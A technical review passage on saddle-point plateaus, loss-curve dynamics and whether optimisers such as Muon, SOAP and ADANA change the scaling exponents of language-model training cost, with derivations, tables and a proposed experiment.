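Rawal and DeWeese use a simple chain to show how long the wait can be. Take L layers with one weight each, and start every weight at a small value ε. The gradient on each weight contains the product of the other L − 1 weights. Near the origin, each weight w therefore grows at the rate

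dw/dt = Γw^(L−1)

where Γ is the correlation between the input and the target, and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The time to grow from ε to a threshold ϑ is ln(ϑ/ε)/Γ for two layers. For three or more it is

(ε^(−(L−2)) − ϑ^(−(L−2))) / ((L − 2)Γ)

With Γ = 1 and ϑ = 0.5, this gives:

| Layers | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
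| 3 | 8 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | 48 | 4,998 | 500,000 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, each unit of time is 100 steps, so a four-layer chain whose weights start at 0.01 is delayed by half a million steps. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the delay with two layers, but multiplies it by about 10 with three layers and about 100 with four.

### When width lengthens the wait

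Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found a case in which wider networks really do take longer to escape. They gave the starting weights of a linear network of width n a variance of n^(−γ) and calculated how far the start is from the nearest saddle point and from the nearest global minimum:

| γ | Distance to a saddle point as n grows | Distance to a global minimum as n grows |
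|---|---|---|
| below 1 | grows | shrinks |
| 1 | stays about the same | stays about the same |
| above 1 | shrinks | stays about the same |

If γ is above 1, wider networks start closer to a saddle point and take longer to leave it. In the limit of infinite width, training makes no progress in any finite number of steps.

The chain formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With γ = 2, each layer initially scales a signal by about n^(−1/2), which serves as ε in the formula. In a four-layer network, the wait then grows roughly in proportion to n. Since the parameter count N grows about as n², the wait grows as N^0.5 and the compute needed to get through the first plateau grows as N^1.5, which is the kind of slowdown Bengio conjectured.

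Whether the delay grows with width depends on the choice of starting weights. At γ = 1, which corresponds to μP, the set of width corrections that keeps the best learning rate constant, wider networks don't start closer to a saddle point. When γ is below 1, training a very wide linear network is almost a convex problem, and for common losses such as the squared error, the loss falls exponentially from the start.

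### When depth lengthens the wait

Rawal and DeWeese extended the chain calculation to deep nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In their setup, the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest start at ordinary size. The time to leave the first saddle point grows as follows when ε shrinks:

| Layers that start small | Escape time |
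|---|---|
| r = 1 | proportional to 1/Γ |
| r = 2 | proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ |
| r ≥ 3 | proportional to ε^(−(r−2))/Γ |

When only some layers start small, the chain formula applies with the number of those layers in place of the total. A 20-layer network with two layers that start small has the same logarithmic delay as a two-layer network, up to a constant. If all 20 start small, the delay grows as ε^(−18).

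Γ is now the length of the average of input times target, so it measures how well a linear function of the input could begin to predict the target. A larger Γ shortens the escape time in proportion. When the target contains several features, their contributions to Γ can cancel. Rawal and DeWeese turned two equally strong features so that they increasingly cancelled, and found that the escape time rose as the formula predicts. If Γ is zero, the theory doesn't apply.

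For r from 1 to 6, the constant measured at one value of ε closely predicted the escape times at other values. The predictions also held on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and with minibatches.

Rawal and DeWeese stress that width affects the escape time only through a constant factor. The theorem holds the widths fixed while ε shrinks, and that factor may depend on the architecture. So the theorem shows that width doesn't change how the escape time depends on ε, but it doesn't rule out a longer escape time for a wider network at a given ε.

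It also covers fully connected networks, where a signal has to pass through every layer. In a transformer, residual connections carry a signal past layers whose weights are still small, so the long delays in very deep chains of layers are probably a poor guide to transformers.

### Plateaus in transformers

Transformers have plateaus too. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on simple algorithms. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers and has to output a copy of the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17.

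A one-layer model soon learned to copy the first number, but its loss then hardly changed for a long time before dropping suddenly. During the plateau, the model tended to repeat outputs. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of its outputs matched the next one, and its internal representations of different positions were nearly parallel.

Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but attention was already shifting towards the right inputs. Gopalani and Hu tested whether this slow shift caused the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When they started the model with its final attention weights and trained the later layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Supplying the final version of the other main block, or of the table that represents the tokens,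 didn't help.

This is strong evidence that attention is the bottleneck, because it comes from intervening in training, not just observing it. The experiments tracked attention and outputs rather than curvature, so they are not direct evidence of a saddle point. A saddle point is still a plausible cause, because the output of an attention layer depends on a product of several weight matrices, and small values in one can slow learning in another, as in the chain.

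Gopalani and Hu saw similar behaviour when they varied the model's width and used more layers or attention heads. So the plateaus aren't peculiar to one size, but this doesn't show how their length changes with size. Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the nearly parallel representations early in the training of two families of larger language models, Pythia and OLMo. If the delay occurs only early in training, it can't account for much of the compute in a long training run.

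### Whether many escapes could add up to a scaling law

A single plateau leaves a visible step in the loss curve, whereas the loss curves of large language models are mostly smooth. But a long series of small escapes from saddle points could look smooth too. For linear networks, we can calculate the total delay from such a series.

A linear network's task is a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. It splits into independent components, each with a strength s, its singular value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the case of one hidden layer in 2014. In the form given by Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, the amount a that the network has learned of a component grows from a small value a₀ as

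a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), so the network learns strong components early and weak ones late. Width appears only through a₀. (The solution assumes that the layers start in balance and that the components don't mix.)

Jacot and colleagues conjectured that deep linear networks with very small starting weights move from one saddle point to the next, learning one more component each time. They proved this for the move from the first saddle point to the second. In one of their runs, a four-layer network of width 100 learned a matrix with three components, and its loss plateaued three times.

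Minibatch noise doesn't remove the stages. Corlouer and colleagues trained a six-layer linear network on five components, and it learned them in the same order with noise as without, but more slowly. The theorems in which noise speeds up escape add noise of a fixed size. Minibatch noise instead almost vanishes near such a saddle point, as the full gradient does, because each example's gradient contains the same products of small weights.

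Now suppose that a task has very many components, with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and that a₀ is one millionth. The squared error left over is the sum of the squared strengths of the components not yet learned:

| Components learned | Time at which the last is half learned | Squared error from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 461 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 3,450 | 0.001 |

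The error falls about tenfold for every roughly eightfold increase in training time, which is close to a power law. The steps also blur together because, from the third component on, each component takes longer to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its strength than the interval before the next one. Many successive escapes from saddle points can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law.

A network with n hidden units can learn at most n components, so its error can't fall below about 1/n. The error therefore includes a size penalty and a training penalty, as in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The training penalty again doesn't depend on size, so adding hidden units beyond those needed for a given error doesn't lengthen the delay, as long as a₀ stays the same.

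The compute-optimal cost, however, grows quadratically with the number of parameters, N. With the numbers of inputs and outputs fixed, a network ten times wider has ten times the parameters and room for ten times as many components. The weakest of these take about ten times as long to learn, so training costs about a hundred times as much. If the strength of the kth component falls as k^(−q) instead of 1/k, the cost grows roughly as N^(1+q). The measured exponents of 1.75 to 2.2 would correspond to q between 0.75 and 1.2. In this model, waiting at saddle points makes cost grow faster than size only because larger networks go on to learn weaker parts of the task.

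The match is only weak evidence, because real networks aren't linear. Rawal and DeWeese found that in a nonlinear network with one output, several features can leave the first saddle point together instead of one by one. A bowl-shaped loss surface with a wide enough spread of curvatures also produces a power law, because gradient descent finishes the steep directions long before the shallow ones.

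Changing the starting weights could distinguish between the two explanations. In the saddle-point model, making a₀ ten times smaller delays each component by about 1.15/s. In a bowl with its minimum far from the origin, starting a little closer to the origin barely changes the training time.

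## Whether a better optimiser changes how cost grows with size

A language model usually sees each piece of text once during training, so the number of tokens in its training data equals the number of steps times the batch size. At a fixed batch size, adding data therefore also adds optimisation steps. With half a million tokens per step, going from 20 to 40 billion tokens adds 20 billion tokens of new text and 40,000 steps.

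The term B/D^β in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. This might be because the model has seen more of the language or because gradient descent has had longer to work, and the formula doesn't separate the two. A better optimiser can do little if the first explanation is right. But if the second is right, larger models need more tokens partly because gradient descent is slow, and the 2013 conjecture is partly correct even though the formula seems to contradict it.

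A better optimiser could then raise β. In compute-optimal training, compute grows as N^(1 + α/β), so with α at one third, raising β from one third to 0.4 would lower the exponent from 2 to 1.83. A model ten times larger would take 68 times the compute instead of 100.

### A scaling law from slow directions alone

Even a bowl with no saddle points can produce a power law. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, derived a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues from a quadratic loss:

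L(θ) = L* + ½ Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Each direction i has a positive curvature λᵢ that falls as a power of i. A network of size N can move only along the first N directions. It incurs a size penalty from the directions it lacks and a training penalty from those it has but hasn't finished learning.

For example, let the curvature in direction i be 1/i, let the share of the starting excess loss in that direction be proportional to i^(−4/3), and let the learning rate be 1. Each step then multiplies the distance left in direction i by 1 − 1/i.

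| Direction | Steps to shrink its distance tenfold | Share of the starting excess in later directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 38% |
| 100 | 229 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2,301 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 23,025 | 4% |

Training for ten times as many steps leaves about half the excess loss, so the excess loss falls as a power law in the number of steps, with exponent one third. The excess loss due to limited model size follows a power law with the same exponent, because a network with N directions can never remove the loss in any other directions.

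The condition number of this network is exactly N, so it rises with size, as Bengio feared. Learning the shallowest of the N directions takes a number of steps proportional to N, and each step takes compute proportional to N, so the compute-optimal training compute grows as N². But a larger network doesn't need more steps to reach a fixed loss, because the directions it adds are shallow ones that a smaller network lacks, and leaving them unlearned makes it no worse than the smaller network. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore grows at most linearly with N. The earlier estimate, in which a rising condition number meant that reaching the same loss took 100 times as much compute, assumed that the larger network had to learn its shallowest directions too.

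Real loss surfaces aren't bowl-shaped, but Volkova and colleagues defend the simplification by citing measurements in which, after early training, positive eigenvalues dominate the Hessian and the remaining negative ones are small.

Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which builds up momentum over the run, has a larger exponent than plain gradient descent in the same bowl. So an optimiser can change the slope of a scaling law, at least when the gradients are exact and data is unlimited.

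### When data is limited too

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a related model in which steps, examples and parameters vary separately. The network has fixed random features and trains only the weights on top of them. The variance of the kth underlying feature falls as k^(−b), and its contribution to the target falls as k^(−a). When one resource is scarce and the other two are plentiful, the excess loss falls as follows:

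| Scarce resource | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Steps, t | t^(−(a−1)/b) |
| Examples, P | P^(−(a−1)) |
| Parameters, N | N^(−(a−1)) |

(The last two rows hold when a − 1 is less than 2b. Beyond that, the exponent stays at 2b.)

Data and model size have the same exponent, and the exponent for steps differs from it by a factor of b. In one-pass training, the number of steps grows with the number of examples, so the term that falls more slowly should determine the measured β.

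If a = 1.5 and b = 1.5, the exponents are one third for steps and one half for both data and size, so steps are the bottleneck and compute-optimal cost grows as N^2.5. An optimiser that learned every direction equally fast would remove that bottleneck. Data would then be the limit, and cost would grow as N². If b is 1 or below, data is at least as tight a limit as steps, so the better optimiser wouldn't change the exponent of N.

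So in this model, training cost grows quadratically with model size even with a perfect optimiser. Real networks may do better, since Bordelon and colleagues observed that networks which learn their own features can have steeper power laws than the fixed-feature theory allows.

### A constant saving or a changed exponent

Suppose a new optimiser makes every token worth ρ tokens under the old one. Replacing D with ρD in the loss formula divides the compute-optimal cost of every model by ρ, but does not change the exponent 1 + α/β, which determines how cost grows with size.

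A changed exponent is different. Suppose the saving is 1.4 times in a small test, and compare three possibilities for how fast the excess loss falls with compute:

| Compute, relative to the small test | Same exponent | Exponent 5% higher | Exponent 5% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

A value below 1 means that the new optimiser needs more compute than the old one.

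The three cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Experiments on optimisers typically cover about a tenfold range of model sizes, or a hundredfold range of compute. Across that range, the first two columns differ by a factor of 1.26 in compute. If the total loss falls as C^(−0.05), that factor changes the loss by about 1.2 percent, and a slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by as much.

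The exponent can change, as Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained transformers that start shallow and gain layers partway through training. The saving over an ordinary transformer grew from 1.55 times at 10²⁰ operations to 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 times at 10²⁵. This saving came from changing the network, not the optimiser, and they class the gains from newer optimisers such as Muon as constant savings.

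### What the newer optimisers do

The usual optimiser for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step. It rescales each parameter separately. Its main rivals treat a layer's weights as a matrix, which lets them rescale combinations of parameters:

- **Shampoo** keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the layer's gradient matrix, and multiplies the gradient on both sides by inverse roots of these averages.
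- **SOAP** runs Adam along the eigenvectors that Shampoo finds.
- **Muon** averages recent gradients into a matrix, which one can write as UΣVᵀ with the singular values in Σ, and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. This makes all the singular values about equal.

If a gradient matrix has singular values 100 and 1, gradient descent moves a hundred times as far along the first direction as along the second. Muon moves about equally far along both, which speeds up progress along the shallow directions where the loss surface is shaped like a bowl.

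Muon could also speed up escape from a saddle point, where the gradient along the way out is tiny. An advantage for Muon therefore isn't by itself evidence for ill-conditioning, the main diagnosis of 2013, over saddle points.

### Changed exponents in simplified models

The largest effect on an exponent comes from Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*. They used networks with fixed random features and measured how the loss fell with the number of features, N. The inputs had variances that fell as i^(−(1+s)), so a larger s means a wider spread between steep and shallow directions. They take s of about 1 as typical of language. These are the fitted exponents:

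| Method | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| Rescaling each parameter, as a stand-in for AdamW | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Equalising singular values, as a stand-in for Muon | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

At s = 1, doubling the number of features cuts the loss by 20 percent with the full natural gradient and by 8 percent with gradient descent.

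However, the full natural gradient solved the equations directly in a single step, while gradient descent got 2,000 steps at every size, so the comparison isn't quite between two speeds of learning. A larger network has more shallow directions, and gradient descent fails to converge along more of them in 2,000 steps. Given enough steps, gradient descent on this convex problem would approach the same solution and the gap would close. The low exponent therefore applies when networks of all sizes train for the same number of steps, as they did in Dauphin and Bengio's experiment.

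The direct solution can't be the whole explanation, because the stand-in for Muon also took 2,000 steps and did almost as well. But that stand-in used the exact inverse square root of a matrix covering all the features, which nobody could compute for a large language model. The fits are also imprecise. They use five sizes, from 200 to 5,000 features, and the 95 percent interval for gradient descent at s = 1 runs from 0.05 to 0.18, which includes the value for the AdamW stand-in.

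In *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) found that an exponent can change temporarily. They studied gradient descent with steps of fixed length, which effectively raises the learning rate as the gradient shrinks. If the loss falls as t^(−r) under ordinary gradient descent, with r below 1, it falls as t^(−2r/(1 − r)) with fixed-length steps, so an exponent of 1/3 becomes 1.

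The growing learning rate eventually reaches the limit set by the steepest curvature or by minibatch noise. From then on, training behaves like ordinary gradient descent with a constant, larger learning rate, so the lasting benefit is a constant factor. Normalising the steps doesn't change the exponents for width and data. In an experiment on image networks, simplified so that their features stay fixed, training accelerated and then the acceleration ended.

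### Plain gradient descent on language models

*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) trained five small transformers with each of two optimisers, AdamW and plain gradient descent (SGD). The loss fell as C^(−0.021) with AdamW and as C^(−0.005) with SGD. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) varied the amount of data for a transformer of about 100 million parameters and found a steeper slope with Muon than with SGD.

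Poor settings for SGD may partly explain both results. The exponents in the first are far below the usual 0.05 or so, and its learning rate was constant. The second used the same seven learning rates for both optimisers, up to 0.008, but SGD often needs much higher rates.

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that the choice of optimiser changes how loss falls during training but not how it scales with the amount of data. With SGD, loss follows a power law in training time with exponent one third, while no single exponent describes the training curves for Adam. When the best learning rate is used for each amount of data, loss follows a power law in the amount of data with exponent one third for both optimisers. The exponent measured from a training curve can therefore differ from the one that determines how much data a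 model needs.

### AdamW against Muon, SOAP and Shampoo

AdamW is the relevant baseline for anyone training a language model today. *SOAP* (2024), which introduced the optimiser of that name, reported that it needed at least 40 percent fewer steps than AdamW for models with 360 and 660 million parameters. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon matched AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute in compute-optimal training.

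Muon needed two changes to work at scale. Liu and colleagues found that its advantage over AdamW shrank in larger models trained on more tokens, because some weights grew too large. When they trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, Muon was faster than AdamW early on, but the gap narrowed later. Adding weight decay, which AdamW also uses to pull weights towards zero, restored Muon's advantage. They also corrected for the shape of each weight matrix, since Muon otherwise makes smaller changes to the individual entries of larger matrices.

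Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many reported gains over AdamW came from tuning AdamW badly. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW twice as fast. They then tuned eleven optimisers one setting at a time, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The matrix methods performed best, but their advantage shrank with model size. AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens to match them on the smallest models, and 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters.

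If that trend continued, the newer optimisers would have the lower exponent. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

They also found that, at a fixed model size, Muon's saving grew with the amount of data. This may not mean that Muon improves the exponent, because they measured the saving by how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. As a model nears the lowest loss its size allows, AdamW needs many more tokens for a tiny improvement, so a small, steady difference in loss becomes an ever larger saving in tokens.

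Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the compute saving shrinks with size because settings are scaled wrongly. They derived μP learning-rate rules for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, all three optimisers kept a compute saving of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings stayed the same at every size, the saving vanished rapidly. Muon's saving was also less than 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters under a rule that works well for AdamW, which makes both learning rate and weight decay inversely proportional to width.

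This is a plausible explanation of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They tuned thoroughly up to 520 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. For AdamW, they checked the extrapolated settings against a full search, and the loss was within 0.003 of the best. A worse extrapolation for Muon would look like a shrinking advantage. The explanation isn't proven, because the two groups also used different batch sizes and data.

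Qiu and colleagues provide another sign that the saving is constant. The best number of tokens per parameter was 9.6 with Adam and 7.4 with Muon. If Muon's only effect is to make each token worth 1.4 tokens with Adam, the number should fall to about 6.9, which is close to the measured 7.4.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) measured how loss fell with compute for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. The exponent was nearly the same for all three, about 0.05. To reach one target loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version.

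### An optimiser whose advantage grows

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an optimiser can change the slope for real language models. AdamW averages roughly the last ten gradients, however long the run is. With small batches, the true gradient hardly changes over ten steps, so in theory such a short average may only rescale the learning rate.

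The ADANA optimiser averages past gradients over a fixed fraction of the training so far, so the average covers more steps as training goes on. The same schedule gives Nesterov's method its larger exponent in a bowl. With noisy gradients, this schedule is unstable on its own because the noise accumulates, so ADANA reduces the weight of the average by a power of the training time.

Ferbach and colleagues trained models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. With the best reduction, ADANA's advantage over AdamW grew with scale and reached about 40 percent in compute. With a weaker reduction, the advantage shrank as models grew, and so did Muon's.

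That fits the theory well, since ADANA changes the part of the algorithm that sets the exponent in the quadratic model. But the gain reaches only 1.4 times at the largest sizes, which is small enough for tuning to matter. The batches were also small, at 65,536 tokens, which favours averaging over long periods but not Muon. Ferbach and colleagues ran only preliminary tests with larger batches, and found hints that the gains would carry over.

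### Why fitted exponents are unreliable

Volkova and colleagues tested whether fitting a separate loss formula to each optimiser can settle the question. They trained more than 250 models using AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and Scion (a relative of Muon). The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

| | α | β | E | Implied cost exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
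| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 2.29 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 2.48 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 2.69 |

The exponents in the table are weak evidence that cost grows faster with size under the better optimisers, because different combinations of coefficient and exponent fit the same points almost equally well. When Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time, the coefficient A for AdamW varied with a standard deviation of 4,612 around 4,966. E is the loss of a perfect model, which can't depend on the optimiser, so any difference between optimisers in the fitted E is also an error in the fit.

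They then kept AdamW's exponents for every optimiser and fitted only two factors for each, one that multiplies N and one that multiplies D. The size factor stayed between 0.95 and 1.02. The data factor for Muon was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on the other, and for SOAP it was 2.57 and 1.75. This simpler law more than halved the error in predicting the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from smaller ones.

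So a constant saving is enough to describe these runs. That doesn't prove the exponents are equal, because equality is an assumption of the simpler law, and any small difference would end up in the data factors. The saving is also smaller in time than in tokens, since the matrix methods take longer per step. SOAP's factor on the first family fell from 2.57 to 1.44 when Volkova and colleagues measured running time instead of tokens.

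| Study | Largest model | Saving over AdamW | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, matrix methods | 1.2 billion | 1.4 to 1.1 times | shrinks |
| Qiu and colleagues, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo | 1.4 billion | about 1.4 times | steady |
| Volkova and colleagues, Muon | 1.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.1 times | assumed steady |
| Ferbach and colleagues, ADANA | 2.6 billion | up to 1.4 times | grows |

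Larger runs show that these optimisers work at scale, but they seldom show whether the optimiser changes the slope of cost against model size, because a comparison at one size can't show whether an advantage is growing or shrinking. Liu and colleagues used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared SOAP and Muon on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and found a slight edge for SOAP.

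### A nearly exact use of curvature

All these optimisers use rough approximations of curvature, so perhaps none is good enough to show what optimisation could achieve. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) tested a method much closer to the ideal on models with 45 and 150 million parameters. The method uses the full Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs. This matrix leaves out the curvature of the model itself and has no negative eigenvalues.

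At each step, they replaced the model with a linear approximation around its current weights and the loss with a quadratic one. They minimised the resulting loss with many small steps of Muon, without ever writing the matrix down, and then searched along the line from the current weights to the solution for the best place to stop.

With enormous batches, this method reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP needed 292, and Muon about 16 times as many as Gauss–Newton. A version that ignored interactions between layers needed 78. Since the method can't deliberately follow negative curvature, bad conditioning probably accounts for most of the steps it saved, and saddle points for few of them. (All the runs started after a short warm-up with AdamW, so any saddle point at the very beginning was already behind them.)

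Fewer steps didn't mean less compute, however. With 240 million tokens in each batch, 54 steps use 13 billion tokens, over four times the compute-optimal amount for the larger model. When every method was limited to 3 billion tokens, Gauss–Newton did about as well as SOAP for batches of up to 4 million tokens. It did better only with larger batches, which left very few steps. With 120 million tokens per batch, it reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4.

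At ordinary batch sizes, then, the number of tokens seems to matter more than the number of steps. But the experiment used Muon on small batches to compute each Gauss–Newton step, so the method could hardly beat ordinary small-batch Muon on the same tokens. The results therefore can't rule out an optimiser that learns more from each token.

The benefit in time is clearer. A better optimiser can reduce the time needed to train a large model, even where it doesn't reduce the compute, because it can make use of the extra machines that Bengio expected to help little. Gauss–Newton kept benefiting from larger batches up to 40 million tokens, while AdamW's gains levelled off near 4 million. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon also wastes less data than AdamW at large batch sizes.

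### An experiment that would separate the two limits

One-pass training can't separate limited data from unfinished optimisation, so an experiment has to break the link between tokens and steps in both directions.

Researchers can measure the limit from optimisation by training each model on fresh text, with batches so large that making them larger no longer helps. Data is then effectively unlimited, and the loss depends on model size and the number of steps, S. Kaplan and colleagues' formula describes this case. Its training penalty falls as S^(−0.76), far faster than the penalty for limited tokens in one-pass training, which has an exponent of about one third. This suggests, but only weakly, that limited data is the tighter constraint, because they estimated the large-batch step counts from runs with ordinary batches and used a formula with no floor on the loss.

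One can measure the limit from data by training each model on a fixed set of text for as many passes as help, with regularisation tuned for each size. If the best loss on new text is lower than after a single pass, the single pass had left some optimisation unfinished; otherwise, the data was the limit. Overfitting complicates this test because it tends to get worse as the model grows, so the best loss found is only an upper bound on the lowest loss the data allows.

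Both measurements would have to cover at least a hundredfold range of model sizes, using AdamW, Muon and an optimiser close to Gauss–Newton, each tuned separately at every size. The 2013 conjecture predicts that larger models have more optimisation left unfinished after one pass over the same text, and that this amount grows more slowly with model size when the optimiser is better.
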